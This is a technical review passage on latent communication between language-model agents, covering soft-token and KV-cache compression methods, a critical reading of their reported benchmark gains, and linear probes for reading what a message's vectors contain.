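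*500xCompressor* (Li, Su and Collier, 2024) kept most of this design but passed on the compressed tokens' keys and values at every layer instead of their final vectors. Li and colleagues trained it on scientific abstracts to compress up to about 500 tokens into 16, 4 or 1. The test abstracts appeared after the training cutoff of the Llama 3 model they used, so the model could not have restored them from memory. 500xCompressor beat ICAE at every ratio, by 12 to 19 points on ROUGE-L (another measure of text overlap) and by 2 to 9 points on answer accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that keys and values preserve information better than single vectors do, especially at high compression.

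The comparison counts tokens, though, and the tokens differ in size. In Llama-3-8B, the keys and values for one position contain 65,536 numbers and a single vector contains 4,096, so one 500xCompressor token is as large as 16 ICAE tokens. Later comparisons also don't show a consistent winner. *FlexComp* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) retrained both methods on the smaller Llama-3.2-1B and scored the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones (F1, out of 100). On six question sets, 500xCompressor led ICAE by 49.1 to 44.7 at 15-fold compression but trailed by 34.6 to 36.9 at 510-fold, the opposite of the original trend.

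### One vector for 1,568 tokens

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) write in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* that encoders can compress a text only about tenfold and still restore it without error. To find out whether the vectors or the encoders set that limit, they removed the encoder. For each text, they placed one vector of random numbers in front of a frozen model, had the model predict the text token by token, and used the prediction error to adjust the vector, repeating this for up to 5,000 steps. A long text took 10 to 20 minutes on one high-end GPU.

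Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce 1,568 tokens from a single vector. A text counted as reproduced if the model predicted at least 99 percent of its tokens correctly, given the true text before each one. The model can write the whole text unaided if every prediction is right, but at 99 percent its output might diverge from the original after the first mistake.

The 1,568-token texts came from old novels that Llama had probably seen in training. Fan fiction published after the model's release gave the same limit, so memorised novels don't explain the result. Random words did lower the limit, to 792 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues account for the gap with a measure they call information gain:

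*C*_H = H_LM − H_LM+mem

H_LM is the text's cross-entropy without the vector, which is the total number of bits needed to correct the model's predictions. H_LM+mem is the same total with the vector. The difference between them, the gain, averaged about 4,870 bits on novels, 4,770 on fan fiction and 4,540 on random words, even though the texts differ twofold in length. The vector therefore removes a roughly fixed amount of uncertainty, and the model restores a text perfectly if its cross-entropy is below that amount. Cross-entropy is roughly 3 bits per token for novels and nearly 6 for random words, so the same vector covers about twice as many tokens of a novel.

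| Model | Tokens of a novel | Tokens of random words | Information gain on novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 | 793 bits |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 bits |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 bits |

By this measure, the result is more modest than the paper's title suggests, since Llama-3.1-8B extracts about 7 percent of the vector's 65,536 bits. The vector takes up more storage than the text would as ordinary characters, but it reduces the number of positions the model has to process. Still, on random text, one optimised vector conveyed about as many bits as ICAE's 128 vectors do by the estimate above, though for a newer Llama. Capacity also grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and 16 of them were enough for Llama-3.2-1B to restore 7,168 tokens.

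However, a latent message has to come from a sender that reads the text once, and the optimised vectors are poor targets for such a sender to learn. Kuratov and colleagues compressed the same 64-token passages many times from different random starting points. All the vectors restored their passage perfectly, yet two vectors for one passage were often no more alike than vectors for two different passages. In every case they examined, some points on the straight line between two vectors for the same passage gave errors. An encoder computes its vector by one fixed rule learned from other texts, and it can hardly learn a rule for vectors that depend on a random starting point and stop working when they shift slightly. The optimiser doesn't need a rule because it can check the receiver's output thousands of times and correct the vector for that one text. The 1,568-token result is therefore evidence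 of how much a frozen receiver can read from a vector, but little evidence of how much text a sender could encode in one.

### What trained compressors lose

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, examined which information a model loses when it compresses text as it reads. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B that read a text in segments of about 2,000 tokens, with gist tokens spread evenly among the ordinary ones. At the end of each segment, the model keeps only the gist tokens' keys and values. The scores below are for this design, the best of the three they compared. The last row comes from a separate test, in which they trained a second Llama to restore passages of novels from the gist tokens.

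| Task | No compression | 4× | 8× | 16× | 32× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with retrieved documents | 61.8 | 60.6 | 57.6 | 55.4 | 53.1 |
| Questions on long documents | 41.6 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 40.4 | 37.6 |
| Ranking documents by relevance | 39.9 | 23.4 | 14.5 | 10.0 | 3.1 |
| Recall of exact items | 93.9 | 40.6 | 26.9 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Tokens restored correctly (%) | – | 77.3 | 39.9 | 19.3 | 10.0 |

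With fourfold compression, the model lost more than half its score on exact recall but almost none on question answering. Deng and colleagues identified three patterns behind the losses.

They call the first "lost by the boundary". The model's predictions were worst at the start of a segment, where everything it has read so far exists only as gist tokens. Later in the segment, it can also read nearby uncompressed tokens. When it had to begin an answer at a boundary, it solved 31.9 percent of GSM8K's mathematics problems, compared with 51 to 52 percent in the main tests.

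In the pattern called "lost if surprise", details that don't fit the topic, such as a door code on a page about roof repairs, tend to disappear first. Deng and colleagues inserted a made-up sentence into a document, assigning a special food or an eight-digit number to either the document's subject or an unrelated "Mr. Tree". At fourfold compression, recall didn't depend on whom the detail belonged to. At eightfold, the model recalled the food in 50.7 percent of cases when it belonged to the document's subject and 35.8 percent when it belonged to Mr. Tree. For numbers, it was 69.2 and 59.0 percent. By 32-fold compression, recall was so poor in both cases that the gap had almost closed.

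The remaining pattern, "lost along the way", appears when the model has to repeat long exact strings, in this case 32-digit identifiers. Without compression, the model got all 32 digits right as often as it got the first four right. With compression, it got all 32 right less than half as often as the first four. The string is spread over several gist tokens, so the model can start correctly and still go wrong later. An error rate of 2.5 percent per digit over the remaining 28 digits would be enough to halve the accuracy.

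Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs*, tested how well xRAG preserves names and numbers. xRAG takes the vector a search engine would use to index a text and converts it, through a small trained adapter, into one soft token for Mistral-7B. When they asked Mistral to write out what the token contained, it reproduced 28 percent of the names, dates, numbers and similar items from passages of one to ten sentences that were not in xRAG's training data. The output mostly preserved the general topic, as expected, because search vectors are designed to match documents by topic.

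Scores on tasks that use the text reflected this unevenly. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, Mistral answered 66.4 percent of questions exactly with the full text, 29.7 percent with the xRAG token and 27.6 percent with no text, so the token conveyed almost no useful information. On summarising scientific papers, similarity to reference summaries fell only from 0.83 to 0.80, and the summaries still resembled those of the right kind of paper. But much of their content was invented, and when another model checked their claims against the papers, the score for support fell from 0.97 to 0.39.

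### Repairs to training

Some of these losses come from how the compressors are trained, and later training methods have reduced them. Deng and colleagues added a reconstruction loss to their own model, in which a single-layer decoder has to restore each short stretch of text from its own gist token. They kept the decoder weak on purpose, so that the gist token has to hold most of the information. They also gave more weight in training to tokens that are hard to predict without the earlier segments. Together these changes raised exact recall from 40.6 to 62.1 at fourfold compression, but by only about one point at 16-fold.

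In *UniGist*, the same group (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later found a deeper cause in training on one segment at a time. A model trained this way can predict most tokens well enough from their uncompressed neighbours, so training does little to teach it to use gist tokens from earlier segments, and its measured attention to them was low. The UniGist method trains without segments. Each token can attend to all earlier gist tokens, a few fixed tokens at the start and roughly the last 128 ordinary tokens, so anything from further back has to come through the gist tokens.

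With Llama-3.1-8B at fourfold compression, UniGist scored 91.3 on exact recall. Activation Beacon, an earlier gist method, scored 61.8, and the uncompressed model scored 99.3. On document ranking, UniGist scored 45.5, Activation Beacon 34.4 and the uncompressed model 55.1. Much of the loss that the 2024 study measured therefore came from faulty training rather than a limit on what gist tokens can hold, at least at this moderate ratio.

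### Gist tokens that read the same passages

When Li and colleagues went from 16 compressed tokens to 4, the quality of the text restored from the encoder's output hardly changed, even though sixteen optimised vectors can hold nearly sixteen times as much as one. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Fix the Structural Bottleneck*. They measured the attention patterns of the gist tokens in ICAE and found that they were highly correlated from one token to another. Many tokens attended to the same parts of the text, while other parts got little attention from any.

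Ordinary attention allows this, because each gist token's weights sum to one independently of the others'. Nothing stops all of them from settling on the same striking phrase. Ye and colleagues replace this step with optimal transport, a method from mathematics for moving goods from suppliers to customers at the lowest total cost. Each text token *t* has a limited supply *ρ*_t, which the model learns to set according to the token's importance. Each of the *K* output vectors must receive the same total, 1/*K*. A plan *Π* states how much each token sends to each vector, and the method looks for the plan that will

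minimise Σ *Π*_tk *C*_tk subject to Σ_k *Π*_tk = *ρ*_t and Σ_t *Π*_tk = 1/*K*

The cost *C*_tk is low when token *t* resembles the average of the stretch of text assigned to vector *k*. Each token has a limited supply, and whatever it sends to one vector is unavailable to the others, so the vectors have to draw on different parts of the text.

Their system, ComprExIT, also takes a weighted mixture of all layers, with separate weights for each token. Most compressors pass on vectors from the last layer only, but when Ye and colleagues trained simple compressors on one layer at a time, the last layer gave the worst results. At fourfold compression with Llama-3.2-1B, ComprExIT reached an average F1 of 66.6 on six question-answering sets, against 56.2 for ICAE and 66.7 for a tuned model that read the full text.

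Overlap seems to be the smaller part of the problem. F1 fell by 4.6 points when Ye and colleagues replaced the transport plan with local-window attention for each vector, and by 17.2 points when they kept the plan but used only the last layer. The correlated attention patterns are also indirect evidence of redundancy, because two gist tokens can attend to the same words and encode different information.

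### Guesswork by the decoder

How much text is restored depends on both the message and the model that decodes it. Deng and colleagues tried two decoders on the same gist tokens at fourfold compression. The full Llama restored 77.3 percent of the tokens, and a single-layer decoder restored 53.9 percent. The larger decoder may be better at reading the gist tokens or better at guessing English, and these scores don't show which. Testing on random text removes the guessing, and so does measuring information gain, which subtracts what the model predicts without the message.

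As another control, Ye and colleagues froze each trained compressor and trained a new 158-million-parameter decoder, starting from random weights, to restore the text from the compressed vectors. The decoder gave the correct token a typical probability of 53 percent with ComprExIT's vectors, compared with between 1 and 2 percent with those of 500xCompressor and ICAE. It started with no knowledge of language, although it learned some during training. The result therefore makes it unlikely that ComprExIT does better merely because its vectors suit Llama.

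The low reconstruction scores are harder to interpret. With Llama-3.2-3B, the model used for this test, as the receiver, ICAE's vectors still gave an F1 of 65.9 on the question sets, compared with 72.9 for ComprExIT. Either those questions need very little of the text, or Llama can extract information from ICAE's vectors that a small new decoder cannot. A failed reconstruction can't rule out the second possibility, because it shows only that one decoder, with the training it had, did not recover the text.

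### Reciting a text and answering questions about it

A model that can reconstruct a message perfectly may still be unable to use it in other ways. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) tested this by optimising a small KV cache for one long document at a time, the same way Kuratov and colleagues optimised single vectors. When the training task was to predict the document's text, the frozen model could recite it perfectly from a cache 107 times smaller than the ordinary one. But the model did badly on other kinds of questions about the document, even though the cache held the whole text.

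They then kept the receiver and the type of cache but changed the training. The model first generated conversations with questions and answers about parts of the document. They trained the cache on these conversations so that the model's predictions would match those it makes with the document in its prompt. On documents of 100,000 tokens and more, the resulting caches matched the full text on average while using 38.6 times less memory. These caches had to hold information for questions nobody had asked yet. The mathematical limits show that this takes a lot of memory in the worst case, but ordinary questions about ordinary documents evidently need much less.

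Łajewska and colleagues found a weaker version of the same gap when they retrained xRAG to use one soft token per sentence, starting with single sentences and moving on to longer passages. Mistral could then restore 50 percent of names, numbers and similar items, up from 13 percent, and 50 percent of plain numbers, up from 9 percent. Its score on HotpotQA rose from 17 to 46 percent when the prompt contained only the relevant paragraphs. With all the documents, including irrelevant ones, it scored 14.5 percent, about half its score with no documents. The reconstruction tests used passages of at most ten sentences, so the names may not have been recoverable from the longer input. Or they may have been recoverable, but Mistral could not pick out the relevant ones among dozens of soft tokens.

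Conversely, a receiver can answer correctly from a message it cannot reproduce accurately. In an example from Li and colleagues, the model restored a mathematical abstract with "Kato modules" in place of "Kato complexes", then used the right term when asked about it. From the same message, it restored another phrase but left it out of an answer that needed it. Zhao and colleagues report that on a fair number of questions, the receiver answered correctly from one compressed vector but incorrectly from 34. They suggest that the larger message preserves surface details that mislead the receiver.

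## Latent messages compared with text on benchmarks

Researchers who design latent messages between agents usually test them by giving the receiver a task and comparing how often it succeeds with a latent message, a written message and no message. They seldom ask the receiver to write the message out. Several groups report that receivers succeed more often with latent messages than with text. How much these results mean depends on what else the receiver could use and on what the researchers trained.

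### A plan sent as hidden states

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Interlat. The sender writes a plan for a task and passes on its last-layer hidden states instead of the words, one vector for each token of the plan. An adapter with a self-attention layer and a projection converts the vectors into soft tokens, which enter the receiver between two markers. The receiver then tries to carry out the task. Most of the tests use ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent does chores by typing commands, with a limit of 20 steps.

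Du and colleagues train the receiver and the adapter on three losses at once:

L = L_task + *λ*_S L_sep + *λ*_A L_align

L_task is the ordinary prediction loss on the correct actions. L_sep compares the receiver's predictions under the matched message *H*, which the sender produced for this task, with those under a mismatched message *H̃* from a different task:

L_sep = −(1/|*S*|) Σ_t JS(*p*(·|*C*_t, *H*), *p*(·|*C*_t, *H̃*))

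The Jensen–Shannon divergence JS measures how far apart two distributions are, *S* is the set of positions in the correct answer, and *C*_t is the text before position *t*. A receiver that ignored the message would make the same predictions in both cases, which would not lower this loss. Because any difference lowers the loss, even a harmful one, L_align pulls the predictions under *H* towards those of a model that reads the written plan. At the start of training, the embeddings of the plan's words also replace a random share of the vectors to make the inputs easier.

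These aids were necessary. Success on familiar tasks fell from 70.5 to 33.1 percent without the mixed inputs, and to 4.1 percent without the adapter, far below the 62.1 percent the receiver reached with no message.

With Qwen2.5-7B as the receiver, Interlat completed 70.5 percent of tasks similar to those in training ("seen") and 65.4 percent of unseen ones. The system gain (accuracy with the message minus accuracy without it) was 8.3 points on seen tasks and 3.2 on unseen ones. This may overstate the message's benefit, because a receiver trained with messages may do worse without one than a model trained without them. Du and colleagues also trained a model without plans from the start, and it completed 65.7 percent of seen tasks and 62.7 percent of unseen ones. Measured against that model, the gain falls to 4.8 and 2.7 points.

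The lead over text also depends on the baseline. Interlat with the written plan in place of the vectors scored 64.3 percent on seen tasks and 62.4 on unseen ones, but a model fine-tuned directly on written plans scored 67.1 and 64.9. The latent message beat the fine-tuned model by 3.3 points on seen tasks and 0.5 on unseen ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the leads were 1.4 and 0.1 points. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the text-trained model scored 38.4 percent overall and Interlat 36.9. Interlat was ahead only at the hardest level, by 15.8 to 15.1. Du and colleagues suggest that hidden states keep several lines of reasoning open, whereas writing text requires choosing one, but a difference of less than a point is weak evidence for that.

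### Shortening the message to eight vectors

A full Interlat message has about 440 vectors. To shorten it, Du and colleagues train a separate sender that produces *K* vectors one after another, feeding each hidden state back in as its next input, while the receiver and its adapter stay frozen. The new sender's loss again has three parts. One is the receiver's error on the correct actions. Another rewards the short message for leading to the same predictions as the full one:

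L_pref = Σ_t *w*_t KL(*p*_t^full ‖ *p*_t^short), with *w*_t ∝ max(H(*p*_t^none) − H(*p*_t^full), 0)

The weights *w*_t are above zero only where the full message makes the receiver more certain than no message would, so agreement elsewhere doesn't count. The last part keeps the average direction of the short message close to that of the full one. The table gives success rates in percent and the time taken to produce the message. "Cut" means an untrained sender's message was truncated.

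| Vectors | Seen, cut | Seen, trained | Unseen, cut | Unseen, trained | Time, cut | Time, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 70.5 | – | 65.4 | – | 9.19 s | – |
| 128 | 64.6 | 68.1 | 60.3 | 62.9 | 3.55 s | 2.25 s |
| 64 | 66.2 | 67.1 | 61.5 | 61.9 | 1.83 s | 1.16 s |
| 32 | 63.6 | 66.9 | 60.2 | 61.9 | 1.03 s | 0.60 s |
| 16 | 64.3 | 66.4 | 60.0 | 61.7 | 0.62 s | 0.33 s |
| 8 | 64.0 | 66.4 | 57.5 | 60.5 | 0.39 s | 0.20 s |
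| None | 62.1 | – | 62.1 | – | – | – |

On seen tasks, eight trained vectors kept about half of the system gain. On unseen tasks, trained messages of every length scored within two points of sending no message. That is about the spread between runs, so there is no sign that the messages helped.

The paper's headline 24-fold speed-up, from 9.19 to 0.39 seconds, is for the truncated eight-vector message, which scored lowest on unseen tasks. The speed-up for the trained version is about 46-fold. The full message is slow because the sender must first write a plan of several hundred tokens. Telling the sender to write a much shorter plan would also save most of that time, so these speed-ups reflect message length more than the difference between text and vectors.

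### Passing on the whole cache

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system that runs several copies of one model in different roles, such as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Each copy reads the question and the instructions for its role. It then takes up to 80 latent steps, using its last hidden state as the next input at each step. Only the final agent writes text.

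A last-layer hidden state is suited to the output matrix *W*_out, which turns it into scores for each word. The first layer expects something else, a row of the embedding table *W*_in. LatentMAS therefore multiplies each hidden state by a realignment matrix:

*W*_a = (1/*β*) (*W*_outᵀ*W*_out + *λI*)⁻¹ *W*_outᵀ*W*_in

Here *β* corrects the scale and *λ* is a small constant for numerical stability. If a hidden state is a mixture of rows of *W*_out, multiplying it by *W*_a yields roughly the same mixture of rows of *W*_in. *W*_a needs no training. Some models use the same matrix for *W*_in and *W*_out, and for those *W*_a does little more than rescale the vector. This may help explain why the reported benefits of realignment differ. Zou and colleagues report gains of 2.3 to 5.3 percent, while *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* found no significant loss on any of three benchmarks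 when *W*_a was replaced with the identity matrix.

After its latent steps, each agent passes its complete KV cache to the next agent, which prepends it to its own. Zou and colleagues prove that the receiver's output is then the same as if it had processed the sender's inputs itself. In the proof, the first layer computes the same keys and values in both cases because the input vectors are the same. If the hidden states match after one layer, the next layer computes the same keys, values and attention output, and therefore the same hidden states.

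They call this lossless transfer, which is accurate when the models are identical and the cache is uncut. However, the theorem compares passing a cache with recomputing it, not with sending text, and it would hold even if the sender's latent steps had produced nothing useful. In *StateBridge*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran LatentMAS on OLMo3-7B-Think, a model from a different family, and it averaged 55.1 percent on five benchmarks, compared with 73.9 for a text version of the same team and 71.8 for a single model. Peng and colleagues attribute the failure to differences in layer structure between models, but every agent in that run was a copy of OLMo3. The theorem therefore applied in full, and accuracy was still almost 19 points lower than with text.

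On Qwen3 and Llama models, Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS achieves average gains of 14.6 percent over a single model and 2.8 percent over text when the agents work in a chain. When several specialists report to a summariser, the gains are 13.3 and 4.6 percent. LatentMAS was also about four times as fast as text. These percentages are probably relative, because the 24 chain comparisons in the main tables show average gains of 7.7 points over a single model and 1.5 over text. About four fifths of the improvement over a single model therefore also appears when the agents exchange text.

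The 1.5-point gain is also spread unevenly across benchmarks. Two programming benchmarks account for nearly half of it, and some of the rest comes from AIME, a 30-problem mathematics exam where a gain of 3.4 points is one more problem solved. *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* reports the opposite for programming, with text well ahead of latent messages.

### Discarding most of the cache

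Li, An and Du (2026), in *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay*, compress the caches that LatentMAS agents exchange. They leave the latent steps alone and shrink the part of the cache that comes from the sender's own prompt, keeping the positions to which its latent steps paid most attention. Their addition, Orthogonal BackFill, tries to save something from the deleted positions. In each attention head, let *V*_keep and *V*_del be the kept and deleted values, and let the columns of *Q* be perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions that *V*_keep already covers. What the kept values cannot express is

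*R* = *V*_del − *V*_del *QQ*ᵀ

The method averages the rows of *R*, weighted by the attention each deleted position received. It keeps only the part of this average along the two or four main directions of *R*, then scales it by the ratio of attention on deleted positions to attention on kept ones. It adds the resulting vector, *δ*, to every kept value and leaves the keys unchanged.

Because the same *δ* is added to every kept position, it shifts the attention output by *δ* times the total weight on those positions, no matter which of them a later token attends to. It can restore a general tendency of the deleted text, but not a detail needed to answer a particular question, such as a door code.

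With 9.9 to 20.2 percent of the prompt positions kept, Qwen3-4B stayed close to its full-cache accuracy on nine benchmarks and exceeded it on several. The messages were 4.7 times smaller, though the system's GPU memory use fell by only 8 percent. BackFill did at least as well as plain deletion on all nine benchmarks, and helped most where deletion had lowered accuracy most. Li and colleagues conclude that the usefulness of the surviving states matters, rather than their number.

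A less interesting explanation is that every agent in LatentMAS reads the question for itself, so much of what the compressor deletes is a second copy of text the receiver already has. As with Chen and colleagues' ten random key-value groups, such a test can't measure how much of a source the remaining 10 to 20 percent would preserve.

### Alignment without training

StateBridge, the method that Peng and colleagues propose, sends hidden states as soft tokens, as Interlat does, but replaces the trained adapter with a calculation. The sender writes its message as usual. The system takes the last-layer hidden states of the final 64 tokens, *S*, and looks up the embeddings of the same tokens, *R*. It centres both sets and whitens them, which means rescaling them to vary equally in all directions. Then it looks for the rotation *Q* that brings one closest to the other:

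minimise ‖*S*_w *Q* − *R*_w‖² subject to *Q*ᵀ*Q* = *I*

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. If *UDV*ᵀ is the singular value decomposition of *S*_wᵀ*R*_w, then *Q* = *UV*ᵀ. The system gives the rotated vectors the scale and centre of *R*, sets their length to that of an average embedding (in Qwen3-4B, the original hidden states are about 140 times too long), and moves each one 30 percent of the way towards the nearest word.

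In a team of four agents, StateBridge beat text by an average of 2.8 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the text and LatentMAS scores match those of Zou and colleagues to the decimal, so they were probably taken from their paper rather than rerun. On the other two models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-32B, StateBridge led text by 2.8 and 2.9 points.

Peng and colleagues believe the vectors convey more than the words, such as the sender's confidence and traces of alternatives. The published equations give some reason to doubt this. With only 64 points in 2,560 dimensions, whitening makes the points nearly equidistant, regardless of their original distances. It does the same to the embeddings, except where a word repeats. Two sets with equal distances have the same shape, so the rotation can map one almost exactly onto the other. Undoing the whitening then produces vectors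 close to the embeddings of the words the sender wrote, so the receiver would get roughly what text would give it. However, an ordinary linear map should come just as close to those embeddings, yet it scored 7.5 points lower on Qwen3-4B, so the implementation may differ from the equations. Passing only the last 64 tokens as text would directly test whether the vectors convey more than the words, but the text baseline passes the whole message.

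Their other evidence is also open to question. In a medical example, the sender's last 16 tokens included the name Plummer–Vinson syndrome, and the receiver restated the plan using the word "koilonychia" (spoon-shaped nails), which did not appear in those tokens. Koilonychia is a textbook sign of that syndrome, so the receiver could have supplied the word from memory. Replacing the vectors with random noise cut the average to 48.8 percent, far below the 71.6 percent that a single model scored with no message. The noise therefore disrupts the receiver and isn't a neutral control.

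### Fusing the caches of different models

One model's unmodified cache is usually useless to another. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) replaced the receiver's cache with the sender's, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell to about chance for every pair of models but one. In the exception, an 8-billion-parameter model sent its cache to a 4-billion-parameter model, which still answered 83.5 percent of a set of school science questions correctly. In the reverse direction, accuracy was 39.2 percent.

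Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, train an adapter to do the conversion. Both models read the same question. For layer *n* of the receiver, the adapter computes a correction from the receiver's own cache *C*_n and the cache *C*ˢ of the corresponding layer in the sender, counting layers from the last one back:

*C*_n^fused = *C*_n + *F*_n(*C*_n, *C*ˢ_m(n))

The fuser *F*_n joins the two caches, passes them through a small network and weights the result separately for each head. A gate controls whether the layer receives a correction, and training pushes the gate towards fully open or fully shut. If the models split text into different tokens, the system matches each of the receiver's tokens with the sender's token that covers most of the same characters. Both models stay frozen, and the adapter learns from 500,000 general instruction examples.

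The receiver was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Each of three senders raised its average on four multiple-choice benchmarks by 9.6 to 11.9 points compared with working alone, and by 3.1 to 5.4 points compared with receiving a written analysis from the same sender. Fu and colleagues ran two controls that help explain the gain. The averages below use Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender unless the row lists another.

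| Set-up | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0 |
| Receiver alone, fine-tuned on the same data | 41.5 |
| Written message, no training | 42.6 |
| Cache-to-Cache, second copy of the receiver as sender | 46.4 |
| Cache-to-Cache | 48.0 |

A second copy of the receiver, reading the same question, adds no new information, yet it still produced 9.5 points of the 11-point gain. Fu and colleagues reasonably take the remaining 1.5 points as a sign that a different model contributes something of its own, but this is a small part of the gain. The adapter has 478 million parameters, nearly as many as the receiver, and the text message had no comparable training. When the converted cache replaced the receiver's own cache instead of being added to it, accuracy dropped to 20.7 percent, no better than guessing.

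A simpler experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that caches can convey information. Fu and colleagues had a model read a few worked examples and then a question, and deleted the examples' part of the cache before the model answered. Accuracy was 62.3 percent, compared with 58.4 percent with no examples and 63.4 percent with the examples left in place. The keys and values at the question's positions evidently retained most of the benefit of the examples.

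*Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) uses a much smaller adapter, which compresses keys and values together through a layer of 128 numbers. The adapter takes up 13 MB, compared with 956 MB for Cache-to-Cache, and scored 31.3 percent on a similar set of benchmarks, compared with 29.1 percent for Cache-to-Cache.

### Bits per token and bits per vector

The usual argument for latent messages is the gap in bandwidth between about 15 bits for a token and about 40,000 for a hidden state, which Du and colleagues cite as well as Liu. The larger figure measures only storage. Zou and colleagues count more cautiously. They assume that a hidden state of width *d* combines *d* independent features, each of which can be present, absent or reversed. There are then 3^*d* possible states, and spelling one out in text takes at least

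*d* log 3 / log |*V*|

tokens, where |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. For Qwen3-4B that is about 236 tokens per vector.

Both figures count the states a vector could be in, but a sender produces only a tiny fraction of them. In LatentMAS the latent steps involve no random choice, so a receiver with the question and the role instructions could compute each agent's cache itself. The message therefore adds no information beyond those inputs.

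Interlat's sender does make random choices when it picks the words of its plan, but its hidden states depend only on the task and on those words. Therefore

H(hidden states | task) ≤ H(plan | task)

To a receiver that knows the task, 440 vectors contain no more information than the written plan does. But they may contain results the sender has already computed, such as the alternatives to each word and the probabilities it assigned them. A receiver might be able to use these results directly but not work them out from the words, in which case the vectors would give it more usable information.

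The extra capacity of hidden states can matter, however, when the sender has read something the receiver has not. If the sender writes only that the side door has a keypad, its hidden states may still contain the code, 4917.

Capacity rarely seems to have limited the receiver's performance in the experiments. StateBridge did worse on all five benchmarks with 128 vectors than with 64, and Latent Cache Flow did worse with an adapter layer of 512 numbers than with one of 256. Peng and colleagues calculate that 64 tokens of text carry at most about 1,101 bits. They don't give a figure for 64 vectors, because it would depend on numerical precision and on how well the receiver can interpret them.

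### What text leaves out

Wenzel (2026), in *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents*, set out to support the idea that models hold knowledge too complex to express in text. The study first measured how much a written message loses, using sparse autoencoders, networks that describe a hidden state as a few active features from a long learned list. When a model's state was converted to text and back, 88 percent of the features disappeared and different ones replaced them. A probe identified the concept a message was about with 99.4 percent accuracy from the sparse features, which were 28 times smaller than the full hidden states, compared with 80.4 percent from text.

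None of this helped on the tasks. On problems that involved concepts in several languages, the latent channel did as well as text but never better, and adding latent features to a written message made no difference. Wenzel concludes that the lost features mostly or entirely encode surface form, such as wording, rather than the meaning the task depends on.

This result is a useful correction to the bandwidth argument, because text lost most of the features and the loss did not hurt performance. But it comes from one study with one type of task, and concepts that have a name in every language are among the easiest to put into words. Wenzel calls for harder tasks. Between different models, the linear alignment also lowered scores by 3 to 10 points, which could have hidden a small advantage for latent messages.

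Vectors did outperform text on a task where the message has to convey more information. In *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026), three agents read different Wikipedia pages and report to one receiver, which combines their reports into an answer. The CacheBack system uses the receiver's question to choose which cache positions to send and drops the other 94 percent. It was faster and more accurate than text agents of the same size in every model family and arrangement tested, even though the text agents also knew the question. Long pages full of names and figures are harder to summarise than a concept, so text may lose more of the information the receiver needs.

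### Where a higher score can come from

A clear lead over text does not show what caused it, and some of it could come from extra computation. Three LatentMAS agents with 80 latent steps each add 240 passes through the model before the last agent begins. In Cache-to-Cache, a second copy of the receiver was enough to produce most of the gain. When *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* removed the transfer between agents, accuracy on mathematics and science stayed the same or rose.

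Role prompts, which tell an agent to plan, criticise or refine, may improve an answer regardless of what the other agents send. A model working alone doesn't get these prompts. In *LatentLens* (2026), LatentMAS scored lower on average than a control with matched prompts.

Training an adapter can also teach the receiver how to do the task. Rossi and colleagues divided the ten paragraphs that come with each HotpotQA question between two copies of Qwen3-0.6B, so that the receiver lacked one of the two paragraphs it needed. Its F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answers, was 24.6 out of 100 without a message, 32.7 with the best written message and 35.1 with a latent one. With all ten paragraphs in its own prompt, the same receiver scored only 30.0, although no message can contain more evidence than the paragraphs themselves. The written message also beat the full text, so some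 of the benefit probably comes from the sender having picked out the relevant facts. But the adapter had also trained on about 70,000 questions from the same dataset, and it may have learned what a HotpotQA answer should look like. Exact matches, which depend heavily on format, rose from 16.8 percent with all the paragraphs to 25.3 percent with the latent message. *HyLaT* (2026) controls for the effect of training by training a text-only version on the same data as its own system.

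The remaining explanation, which most of these papers have in mind, is that the message carried information about the question and the receiver used it. Accuracy alone can't show that this happened. Zhang and Emu (2026) point out in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* that the same score could depend on the mere presence of a message, on content specific to the example, or on information that only a separate agent could supply.

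## What probes and text decoders can read from a message

Researchers can examine a message's vectors directly with probes or text decoders. A text decoder is a language model that takes a vector as input and describes it in words. Both tools can show that a message contains some piece of information, but not that the receiver used it, because the receiver takes no part in the test.

### How a linear probe works

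Suppose a researcher has the vectors a sender produced for several thousand pages of building notes, and wants to know whether they record if the side door has a keypad. The simplest tool is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in a vector *h* by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

*p*(keypad | *h*) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The function σ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the offset *b* to fit labelled examples, and the researcher then checks the probe on examples left out of training. The weights define a direction in the space of vectors, and the probe works if pages with a keypad produce vectors further along that direction than other pages do.

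Testing on new examples is essential because the probe has so many weights. On hidden states of 2,560 numbers, it can fit any labels, even random ones, to 2,561 typical vectors. Success on new examples is better evidence, but the probe may still have learned a shortcut, such as which words go with which label.

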